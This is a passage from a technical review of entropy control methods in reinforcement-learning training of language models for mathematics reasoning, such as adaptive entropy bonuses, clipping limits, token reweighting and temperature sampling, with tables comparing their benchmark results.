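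In theory, an entropy target has an advantage over a fixed coefficient, because the best policy under a fixed coefficient always makes some errors. Under a target, the best policy is the most accurate one that has at least the required entropy, and it makes no errors if the correct responses are varied enough. If ten of a million possible responses are correct, choosing evenly among those ten gives 2.3 nats of entropy. A target of 2 nats then doesn't reduce accuracy, while a target of 5 nats limits it to about 81%. But the target constrains only entropy, so during training the model can also reach it by varying its mistakes.

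### A run with constant entropy

Jin and colleagues used this adaptive coefficient to hold Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its starting entropy of 0.37 nats, and also tried a target of 0.2. These are the single-sample accuracies:

| Benchmark | Ordinary GRPO | Target 0.37 | Target 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 31.41% | 33.96% | 32.92% |
| AIME 2025 | 14.90% | 18.65% | 16.30% |
| MATH500 | 72.09% | 73.98% | 69.05% |
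| AMC 2023 | 75.43% | 68.52% | 69.34% |
| Minerva | 31.14% | 31.66% | 27.63% |
| Mathematics average | 44.99% | 45.35% | 43.05% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 12.37% | 6.31% | 7.16% |
| Final entropy | 0.018 nats | 0.309 nats | 0.197 nats |

Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 10.0% before training, so the model improved greatly while keeping most of its entropy, but this does not show that keeping entropy high improves accuracy. The mathematics average rose by only 0.4 points, because a loss of 6.9 points on AMC offset most of the gains elsewhere. The AIME 2025 gain is less trustworthy than the others, since Jin and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which saved version of each model to test. The lower target produced a worse average than high entropy or none, which is hard to explain as an effect of the entropy level. Coding accuracy was about half that of ordinary GRPO, although all three models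 trained only on mathematics.

### More entropy for harder problems

A single coefficient gives the entropy bonus the same weight on easy and hard problems. In *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on school-level problems from GSM8K and on competition problems. A stronger bonus improved accuracy after training on the hard set but reduced it after training on the easy set. At a coefficient of 0.1, however, accuracy collapsed with both sets.

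Their method, Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), therefore gives each question its own coefficient:

$$\lambda(q) = \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ \rho - g(q))}{\rho},$$

where $g(q)$ is the share of the group's responses that are correct and $\rho$ is a cut-off, 0.2 by default. In a group of eight, a question with no correct response gets the full coefficient $\alpha$, a question with one gets 0.375 of it, and a question with two or more gets no bonus. A thermostat adjusts $\alpha$ to keep average entropy near a target, which AER sets at 40% of the entropy measured in the first training step.

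Adding the parts one at a time on Qwen3-8B-Base gave these averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Version | Single-sample accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.0% |
| Tuned fixed coefficient | 48.8% |
| Adaptive coefficient with a target | 53.5% |
| Full AER | 55.4% |

Making the coefficient adaptive added 4.7 points, which is the best evidence that poor control was limiting the bonus's benefit. Even the fixed coefficient added 2.8 points here, more than in any of the eleven earlier comparisons.

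Accuracy was highest, at 55.8%, with $\rho = 0$, where only questions with no correct response get a bonus. GRPO has no reward signal on those questions, so the bonus never conflicts with the reward, but only the thermostat keeps the bonus from flattening the distribution. The thermostat can reduce $\alpha$ to zero but can't make it negative, so AER can't push entropy down if something else raises it.

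### Changing the clip limits

DAPO raises the upper clip limit from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%, which mainly helps rare tokens in correct responses. If each batch raised a token's probability exactly to the limit, a token starting at 0.01 would reach 0.062 after ten batches under the old limit and 0.118 under the new one.

The lower limit has the opposite effect. It mostly protects rare tokens in wrong responses from losing more probability, which keeps entropy up. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects from that of the reward. For a natural policy gradient step, the change in entropy is proportional to

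$$\mathbb{E}[A\,s] \;+\; p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-A,0)\,s \mid \text{below lower limit}\big] \;-\; q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(A,0)\,s \mid \text{above upper limit}\big],$$

where $s = -\log\pi(a) - H$ is positive for rare tokens and negative for likely ones, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of drawing a token beyond each limit. The first term is the effect of the reward without clipping. Since most tokens beyond the limits are rare, the second term is usually positive and the third usually reduces entropy.

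The effect of clipping on entropy depends on how concentrated a language model's predictions are. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 91% after 240 steps. When Park and colleagues trained a model with random initial weights, whose predictions were nearly uniform, clipping neither raised nor lowered entropy.

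To isolate the effect of clipping, they trained a pretrained model on random rewards, from which it could learn nothing. Entropy still fell when both limits were 20%, so the upper limit had the stronger effect. They confirmed this with real rewards by copying a model partway through training and giving each copy the same update with different limits. The lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005 nats, and the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.0016.

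Removing a limit altogether had these effects on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over four benchmarks and three runs:

| Clip limits | Single-sample accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 20% | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Without the upper limit, the model solved more problems at least once and was about as accurate per response. But the standard deviation of its MATH500 accuracy across the three runs rose from 2.0 to 11.0 points, so at least one run probably went badly wrong.

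Raising the upper limit changes which way entropy drifts, but it does not hold entropy at a chosen level. In Jin and colleagues' run, DAPO's limit pushed entropy above its starting level and lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point. Wang and colleagues, who developed SCOPE-RL, tried upper limits of 40% and 50% on the same model, and average accuracy fell from 51.6% to 47.3% and 46.7%, respectively. A researcher could tighten the lower limit instead, but when Jin and colleagues reduced it to 12%, entropy ended at only 0.047 nats and accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

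Rounding errors can also shift the effective limits. Many trainers store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues found that this rounding makes tokens reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often, the reverse of DAPO's correction. For a token with a probability near 0.01, the possible probability ratios include 0.779, 0.804, 1.169 and 1.206, but nothing between the first two or the last two. About half the time, therefore, a true ratio of 1.19 becomes 1.206 and exceeds the upper limit of 1.2, and a true ratio of 0.79 becomes 0.804 and stays above the lower limit of 0.8.

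Calculating the ratios in full precision fixes this. With numerical fixes alone, Petrenko and colleagues' model completed 79% of the normal tasks and 71% of the harder ones in AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps. They also propose two methods that steer entropy towards a target. ADAPO adjusts the clip limits and REPO adjusts the advantages. Both did better than other methods that make several updates per batch, and nearly matched training with fresh responses for every update.

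Petrenko and colleagues also prove that clipping at 20% keeps entropy after each batch between 0.8 and 1.2 times its value before the batch. This bound is too loose to prevent collapse, because entropy could still fall by 89% over ten batches.

### Reweighting tokens

Clip-Cov cancels updates to high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov penalises them. Neither method sets a target level of entropy, and in Jin and colleagues' tests, entropy fell from its starting level to about 0.2 nats with both.

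Clip-Cov's accuracy was 44.96%, almost the same as ordinary GRPO's 44.99%. Cancelling the same share of tokens, chosen at random from those with positive advantages, gave 44.88%. Choosing tokens by covariance may matter more when the model gets many attempts, because Pass@64 was 75.8% with Clip-Cov, 73.1% with random cancellation and 71.3% with GRPO.

The covariance also poorly predicts how entropy changes at a particular position. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared it with the measured change in token entropy in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* and found rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08 across three models. Their estimate, which also uses the entropy at each position and accounts for clipping, reached 0.61 to 0.72. Their method, STEER, gives less weight to tokens for which it predicts a large change in entropy.

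OPEFO, from Xu and colleagues, uses a similar estimate to balance the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it. If $U$ is the total estimated increase in a batch and $D$ the total decrease, it computes

$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U},$$

then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda$ and the entropy-lowering ones by $1-\lambda$. With $U = 1$ and $D = 3$, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. OPEFO aims for no change in entropy rather than a particular level, so errors in the estimate can add up. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, entropy nevertheless stayed smooth and stable.

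On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OPEFO averaged 52.4% accuracy and ordinary GRPO averaged 45.5%. But OPEFO makes one update per batch, while the GRPO run made eight. GRPO with one update per batch and a higher learning rate scored 50.1%, even though its entropy collapsed. Two thirds of the gain therefore came from changes that did not preserve entropy.

The remaining 2.3 points are surprising because $\lambda$ averaged only 0.001, so OPEFO typically changed the weight of an update by about 0.1%. Such a small correction can stabilise entropy, since the increases and decreases are large and nearly cancel, but it is harder to see how it would improve accuracy so much. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0.001 gave 49.8%, slightly less than GRPO with one update per batch, so any benefit seems to depend on adjusting $\lambda$ from batch to batch.

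Jin and colleagues' positive-advantage reweighting is simpler and does have a target entropy. It multiplies the updates for tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight rises by 0.05 when entropy is above the target and falls by 0.05 when it is below. A lower weight reinforces correct responses less, which lets the penalties on wrong responses push entropy back up.

The most direct comparison between changing the bonus and changing the update used the same model and an entropy target of 0.2 nats for both. Positive-advantage reweighting, which changes the update, scored 45.66%, while the adaptive bonus scored 43.05%. However, the adaptive bonus scored 45.35% with a target of 0.37 nats, so its disadvantage may be specific to one target or one run.

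### Sampling at a different temperature

SCOPE-RL controls entropy through a small number of extra correct responses. Wang and colleagues add about 64 of them to each batch of 4,096 ordinary responses. If entropy is below the target, the model writes the extra responses at a higher temperature, and if it is above the target, at a lower one:

$$T = 1 + H_{\text{target}} - H,$$

with $T$ kept between 0.8 and 1.2. With a target of 0.5 nats and a current entropy of 0.4, the temperature is 1.1.

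A short calculation shows why this works. If the model samples a token at temperature $T$ and the trainer reinforces it as though the temperature were 1, the expected push on each token's logit is

$$\pi_T(a) - \pi(a),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the distribution at temperature $T$. This ignores whether the answer is correct. For tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a temperature of 1.2 gives 0.854, 0.125 and 0.020. Training therefore lowers the first logit and raises the other two. A lower temperature does the opposite, so SCOPE-RL can push entropy in either direction. Filtering for correct answers means that it mostly reinforces unusual tokens that led to success.

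The calculation also explains one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which correcting for the difference in temperature removed the expected push and entropy fell again. Entropy also collapsed when the extra responses included wrong ones as well as correct ones, but it rose above 7 nats when all the extra responses were wrong. It collapsed too when they generated the extra responses at the ordinary temperature, and when they raised the temperature for all of GRPO's sampling.

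On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues ran SCOPE-RL and GRPO with three random seeds each and the same total number of responses. SCOPE-RL had the higher average on all 12 benchmarks, although several differences were no larger than the variation between seeds. It also avoided GRPO's loss of coverage on Qwen2.5-7B, where Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was 80.0% before training, 73.3% after GRPO and 86.7% after SCOPE-RL.

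SCOPE-RL needs enough correct responses to learn from, so it offers little help on problems the model almost never solves. Wang and colleagues generally use training data on which the model starts with an accuracy above about 30%.

### How the methods compare

These are average single-sample accuracies from the papers that introduced the new methods:

| New method and model | GRPO | Higher upper limit | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov | New method |
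|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-advantage reweighting, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 45.7% |
| AER, Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.9% | 45.3% | 50.1% | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| AER, Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.0% | 51.3% | 55.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
| OPEFO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.5% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| OPEFO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.8% | 49.1% | 50.3% | 50.3% | 51.9% |
| SCOPE-RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.6% | 51.9% | – | 52.4% | 54.8% |
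| SCOPE-RL, Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6% | – | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| SCOPE-RL, Qwen3-4B | 67.8% | 68.0% | – | 68.3% | 69.7% |

(For OPEFO on Qwen3-4B-Base, the Clip-Cov and KL-Cov figures are averages of the individual benchmark scores, because the paper's printed averages do not match them.)

Each new method scores highest in the paper that introduces it, but Clip-Cov's results vary more between papers than the results of different methods vary within most papers. Clip-Cov scored 9.0 points higher than GRPO in one experiment and no higher in another. Differences in the GRPO baseline probably explain much of this variation. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GRPO scored within 0.6 points of Clip-Cov on both models when trained with one update per batch.

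AER, which changes the bonus, and Clip-Cov, which changes the update, finished within 1.0 point of each other on both models, so the table does not show which approach is better. On the larger model, both beat a tuned fixed bonus by more than 6 points. How well a method controls entropy may matter more than which part of training it changes.

### Does the best target carry over?

No entropy target is safe to reuse across experiments. An absolute target such as 0.2 nats is a poor starting point because entropy before training depends on the model, the data and the sampling temperature. It can differ even when the model and training data are the same. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 0.37 nats in Jin and colleagues' experiments and at about 0.25 in Xu and colleagues', so a target of 0.2 would cut entropy by about 45% in the first case and 20% in the second.

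AER's solution is to set the target as a share of the starting entropy. Zhang and colleagues got their best result at 40%, with similar accuracy at 50% and 60% and lower accuracy at 30% or less and at 80% or more. But other methods worked best at much higher levels:

| Method | Model | Best target tested | Share of early entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AER | Qwen3-8B-Base | – | 40% |
| Adaptive bonus | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.37 nats | 100% |
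| SCOPE-RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.50 nats | about 200% |

The last two rows use the same model and training problems, so differences between models don't fully explain the disagreement. Part of it may come from how the researchers tested accuracy. Jin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, where high entropy can lead to mistakes. Wang and colleagues measured single-sample accuracy at 0.1, which removes nearly all the randomness. A high entropy target then barely lowers the measured accuracy, even if the model would make more mistakes at its training temperature.

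The best target is also uncertain. SCOPE-RL averaged 53.0% with a target of 0.25 nats, 54.8% with 0.50, 53.5% with 0.75 and 53.1% with 1.00. More than half of the 1.8-point gap between the 0.50 and 0.25 targets comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. All four targets beat GRPO's 51.6%, so avoiding entropy collapse may matter more than finding the exact level.

Some evidence suggests that a reasonable target still works with other models and training data. Wang and colleagues kept SCOPE-RL's target at 0.5 nats for all four models and improved on GRPO each time. Zhang and colleagues tried AER on another training set with two models, without changing its settings. Accuracy rose faster than GRPO's early on and finished above or level with it. Neither group repeated the search for a target on the new models, so these tests show that a setting can remain useful, but not that it remains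 the best one.

Even less is known about other tasks, since most of these experiments trained only on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of easy and hard problems suggests that the best entropy level depends on difficulty. If so, it should also change during training, because hard problems become easier as the model improves. A fixed target cannot adjust to that change, and AER adjusts only partly, by moving the bonus to the questions the model still fails.

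## Does higher entropy mean better exploration?

Higher entropy does not reliably mean better exploration. In mathematics, models with higher token entropy tend to solve somewhat more problems when they get many attempts, but entropy does not predict the accuracy of a single response well. Entropy rises when a model tries new lines of reasoning, but also when it varies its wording, makes a wider range of mistakes or starts to break down.

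### Six methods compared

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on the same 8,000 problems with six methods, which did not include the plain entropy bonus. Four were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The other two were EP-GRPO, which uses token entropy to adjust advantages, and GTPO, which limits how much penalties on wrong responses can raise entropy.

These are the results on MATH500. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always picks the most likely token. "Strategies kept" is the effective number of different correct strategies, divided by the untrained model's number.

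| Method | 3B: greedy | 3B: Pass@64 | 3B: strategies kept | 7B: greedy | 7B: Pass@64 | 7B: strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 72.8% | – | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
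| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Entropy did not predict greedy accuracy. On the 3B model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. GTPO's entropy was close to zero after a quarter of training, but its greedy accuracy was only 2.8 points below GRPO's on the 3B model and 0.8 points below on the 7B model.

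GTPO lost exploration, which greedy accuracy doesn't measure. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 37 fewer problems than GRPO at 3B and 17 fewer at 7B, and it did worse than the untrained models. It also kept the fewest strategies. Trained models that kept more strategies generally had a higher Pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 at 3B and 1.00 at 7B. Yu and colleagues call this link exploratory because it is based on only six models at 3B and five at 7B.

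GTPO's Pass@64 also shows that a model whose average entropy is near zero can still give varied responses. A model with no entropy would write the same response 64 times, so its Pass@64 would equal its greedy accuracy. At 3B, GTPO's Pass@64 was 25 points higher than its greedy accuracy. Even an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, equivalent to about 150 equally likely responses.

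These comparisons can cast doubt on a strong link between entropy and accuracy, but they could easily miss a weak one. Each result comes from a single training run, and a greedy score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. Averages over all five benchmarks are even less reliable. KL-Cov had the best average at 7B (35.7%, against 31.7% for GRPO) because it answered about eight more questions correctly than GRPO on four short tests, even though it answered 16 fewer correctly on MATH500.

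One run failed completely, with Clip-Cov's accuracy on the 7B model falling from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then, most groups contained only wrong responses, so there was almost no reward signal to help the model recover. (The table shows this model at step 3,600, for which the paper gives both 60.8% and 72.8%, perhaps from different sets of problems.)

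*HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which covers training on very few examples, also reports that moderate entropy was not enough for a high score. Several methods reached it but scored much lower than the paper's own method, which imitates how entropy changes over time on general problems.

### One attempt or many

The correlations that Jin and colleagues measured also depend on the number of attempts. On the five mathematics benchmarks, entropy had no consistent link with single-sample accuracy, but it correlated positively with Pass@64 on all five, from +0.13 on AIME 2024 to +0.59 on AMC 2023. The correlations were negative for coding (−0.19) and instruction following (−0.32), neither of which was part of the training.

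This is roughly what we would expect if entropy mainly measures how much responses differ. More varied responses are more likely to include a correct one, but the variety doesn't make a typical response better. However, we can't conclude from the correlations that higher entropy caused the better coverage.

Jin and colleagues also found that an entropy bonus has a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses a higher probability per token than wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. An entropy bonus reduced this effect, and a negative coefficient, which pushes entropy down, made it worse. A bonus could therefore be useful to someone who relies on a model's confidence, even if it doesn't make the model more accurate.

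### Entropy in right and wrong responses

Average token entropy combines two groups of responses. If $C$ is the model's accuracy on a problem, then

$$H_{\text{token}} = C\,H_{\text{right}} + (1-C)\,H_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $H_{\text{right}}$ and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average token entropies of correct and wrong responses. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.4 nats. When accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the overall average falls from 0.30 to 0.24 nats, although neither kind of response has become more uniform. The model has simply made fewer mistakes.

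Yu and colleagues also split sequence entropy this way, with an extra term for the uncertainty about whether the response will be right. They then divide the entropy of correct, validly reasoned responses into variety of strategy and variety of wording within a strategy. Only variety of strategy involves different ideas, and it is usually tiny compared with variety of wording.

Wrong responses had higher token entropy in all 12 models that Yu and colleagues compared. Hard problems alone could explain this, since they cause both uncertainty and mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only problems for which a model had at least eight right and eight wrong responses, which left 40 to 57 problems per model. Wrong responses still had higher entropy in every model, and the 95% interval excluded equality for all but the two GTPO models.

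An entropy bonus on all responses may therefore preserve a lot of uncertainty in responses that turn out wrong. Fu and colleagues give the same reason for counting entropy only among correct responses. But this uncertainty isn't always wasted, since Yeo and colleagues' restart experiment suggests that some of it comes from points where the model could still have reached the right answer.

Yu and colleagues also tested the covariance formula for changes in entropy, with measured logit changes in place of advantages. It correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in its size. The formula therefore works well when the actual update is known, but it doesn't show whether the lost entropy was useful.

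### Raising and lowering entropy both helped

Gu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Exploration in RLVR*, found that accuracy improved when they raised entropy through correct responses, and also when they lowered it through wrong ones. They started with a simple method that gives every correct response an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. GRPO's advantages depend on the share $p$ of correct responses in the group:

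$$A_{\text{right}} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/2}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/2}.$$

When two of eight responses are correct, each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58, as in the earlier example. When six are correct, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73.

Using GRPO's advantages only for correct responses kept entropy higher than the simple method did, because reinforcing correct responses lowers entropy fastest on easy problems, where GRPO reinforces them least. Using GRPO's advantages only for wrong responses lowered entropy, because GRPO penalises mistakes on easy problems more, and those mistakes tend to be unlikely responses.

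These are average accuracies on five benchmarks for Qwen3-4B. The middle column adds up the advantages in a group with two correct responses in eight:

| Advantages | Total reinforcement / total penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always +1 or −1 | 2.0 / 6.0 | 53.7% |
| GRPO's for correct responses only | 3.5 / 6.0 | 55.3% |
| GRPO's for wrong responses only | 2.0 / 3.5 | 54.5% |
| GRPO's for both | 3.5 / 3.5 | 56.5% |

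Gu and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of entropy: "informative" entropy, which keeps different solutions available, and "spurious" entropy, which adds noise. But they assign these labels according to whether accuracy rose, so the labels don't explain the result.

Another possible explanation is the balance between reinforcement and penalties. In the table, accuracy was higher when the two were closer to balance, and GRPO balances them exactly. Gu and colleagues also tested reversing the effect of $p$ for one kind of response at a time. One reversal raised entropy and the other lowered it, but both made the model less accurate than GRPO did. The lower accuracy may have come from imbalance rather than the change in entropy, because in both reversed versions penalties outweigh reinforcement three to one when two responses in eight are correct.

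Using GRPO's advantages for correct responses reduced the share of training problems on which every response in the group was wrong. Adding a tuned entropy bonus to the simple method instead raised entropy but left that share about the same, so the extra entropy evidently did not help the model solve new problems. GRPO's advantages probably helped because they reinforce rare successes more strongly.

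Gu and colleagues' method, AsymGRPO, replaces the ½ with a separate exponent for each kind of response. It reached 59.4%, compared with 57.5% for GRPO with an entropy bonus and 58.8% for GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. AsymGRPO's entropy was similar to GRPO's, so its gain did not come from higher entropy overall. Part of the lead may be luck, because 59.4% is the best score from a grid of settings tested on the same benchmarks, and changing the exponent for wrong responses from 0.4 to 0.5 cut the score to 56.6%. On two other models, AsymGRPO beat GRPO by 2.1 and 2.3 points.

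### Training a model to be more certain

Lowering entropy can raise accuracy even without feedback on which answers are right. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models only for being confident. Most of the base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting accuracy.

The early gain came mainly from answer format. A checker usually looks for the final answer in a marked box, and it rejects a correct answer written anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues counted the responses of Qwen2.5-3B to almost all of the 500 problems in MATH500:

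| Training steps | Correct and properly formatted | Correct but badly formatted | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

After 20 steps, the score had risen by 28 problems, but the model got two fewer answers right. After 40 steps, it had lost 30 correct answers. (The paper says that the total fell to 235, but its detailed counts give 261, so it appears to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

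Zhang and colleagues suggest that the untrained model often rambles and reaches its length limit before answering. Making it more certain shortens its responses. With further training, the model also stops using words such as "but" and "wait", which often signal reconsideration, and then commits to its first idea too early.

This explanation fits the difference between base models and instruction-tuned ones, which already follow format instructions well. Zhang and colleagues blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends that started with an entropy of 0.49 nats or more improved, while those at 0.44 or less improved little or not at all. But blending also changes how well a model follows format instructions, so starting entropy may not be the cause of the difference.

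Format doesn't fully explain the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math, which kept rising throughout training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to the model's extensive mathematical knowledge. Greater certainty helps if a model's most common answer is already right. For example, if a model answers a question correctly half the time and gives five different wrong answers 10% of the time each, always choosing the most common answer raises its accuracy on that question from 50% to 100%. If a wrong answer is the most common, the same change lowers accuracy to zero.

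### Training on an entropy bonus alone

Raising entropy without any reward can also improve accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with only the entropy bonus raised its MATH500 accuracy by 27.4 points. Tianle Wang repeated the experiment with a single training problem and no other term in the objective, and reported in a blog post that accuracy rose from 39.8% to 63.8% by step 60.

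Better exploration can't be the reason. Exploration improves a model by finding good responses that training then reinforces, but here the trainer had no information about which responses were right.

The added randomness did not help at test time either. Both experiments measured greedy accuracy on MATH500, and Tianle Wang found that sampling at a temperature of 0.6 gave lower scores. If every token had its own independent logit, small updates from an entropy bonus would bring probabilities closer together but never change which token is most likely, so the greedy response would stay the same. The gain must therefore come from shared parameters, because raising entropy in one context changes which tokens are most likely in others.

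Answer format is again a likely explanation. Base models can score far below their ability. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the untrained 7B model had a greedy accuracy of 36.0%, lower than the 3B model's, although it solved 94.8% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. Yiping Wang and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it with ordinary rewards on one problem it could already nearly solve. They attribute much of the gain from training on some single problems, and on full training sets, to better formatting.

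If a base model loses many points to bad habits, slightly raising or lowering its entropy might break them. That would explain why both seem to improve accuracy. However, the researchers report similar gains from the entropy bonus alone on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned and should have fewer formatting problems. Counting correct answers regardless of format, as Zhang and colleagues did, would show how much of each gain comes from more correct answers rather than better formatting.

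### Random rewards

Some models improve when a coin flip decides which responses earn a reward. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), Shao and colleagues first reported large gains from random rewards in Qwen's mathematics models and attributed them to clipping. Clipping's upper limit lets a likely token gain more probability than an unlikely one, which could favour solutions the model has memorised. Wu and colleagues found signs that these models had seen MATH500 problems before. However, Oertell and colleagues found no consistent benefit from random rewards.

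Chen and colleagues tested whether clipping explains the accuracy gains from random rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such rewards with and without it. Entropy fell and accuracy sometimes declined with clipping, while entropy rose and accuracy often improved without it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. It clearly influenced entropy, but it can't have caused the accuracy gains, since they also appeared without it.

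Memorised problems do not fully explain the gains either. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, although its gradients exploded around step 150 and accuracy then dropped sharply. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, whose training data may have included the same test problems, improved less.

Random rewards can raise entropy because models are usually very confident. Chen and colleagues show that, for a choice between two tokens, random updates without clipping raise entropy on average if the more likely token has a probability above about 0.82, and lower it if the probability is below that. The simpler covariance formula, based on advantages, predicts no change.

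It is still unclear why accuracy rises. Chen and colleagues argue that strong models lose less when rewards are random. In a group of 16 with 12 correct responses, accurate rewards would give the correct ones a total advantage of 3, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce this by 3 on average. With eight correct responses, the total and the average loss are both 4, so the average signal in favour of correct responses is zero in both cases. The smaller loss can explain why training is less erratic for strong models, but not why they improve.

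The gains also depend on the training problems. When Chen and colleagues trained models on old AIME problems with clipping, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving, while two stronger models improved steadily early on. Lower entropy is risky on hard problems because a model may become more certain of a wrong answer.

### Entropy eruptions in agents

Rising entropy can also be a sign that training is breaking down. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* describes this in agents, which are models that complete a task over many steps. The experiments used AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

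Entropy first fell as the models learned to write valid commands. Then it surged, although the objective had no entropy bonus, because penalties on failures also make successes less likely, as described earlier. This effect is strong at this stage because the model represents successful and failed attempts very similarly. As the probabilities flattened, attempts became more varied and interfered with each other less. The model then favored successful attempts again, which made its attempts more alike and led to another surge.

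The extra variety was mostly harmful. During entropy surges, the models more often repeated sentences and chose product features that were not on the page. Some of these habits lasted after entropy fell, because an attempt full of repeated sentences still earns a reward if it succeeds. In one run, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters stopped earning any reward on WebShop after a surge.

The proposed remedy, SEAL, trains the model to represent successful and failed attempts differently. It reduced the surges and raised success rates in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models, two training algorithms and both tasks. The success rate rose from 0% to 79.7% for the Llama run that had collapsed, and by 1 to 14 points in the other comparisons. SEAL also gives the model extra information about which attempts succeeded, so preventing the surges may explain only part of the improvement.
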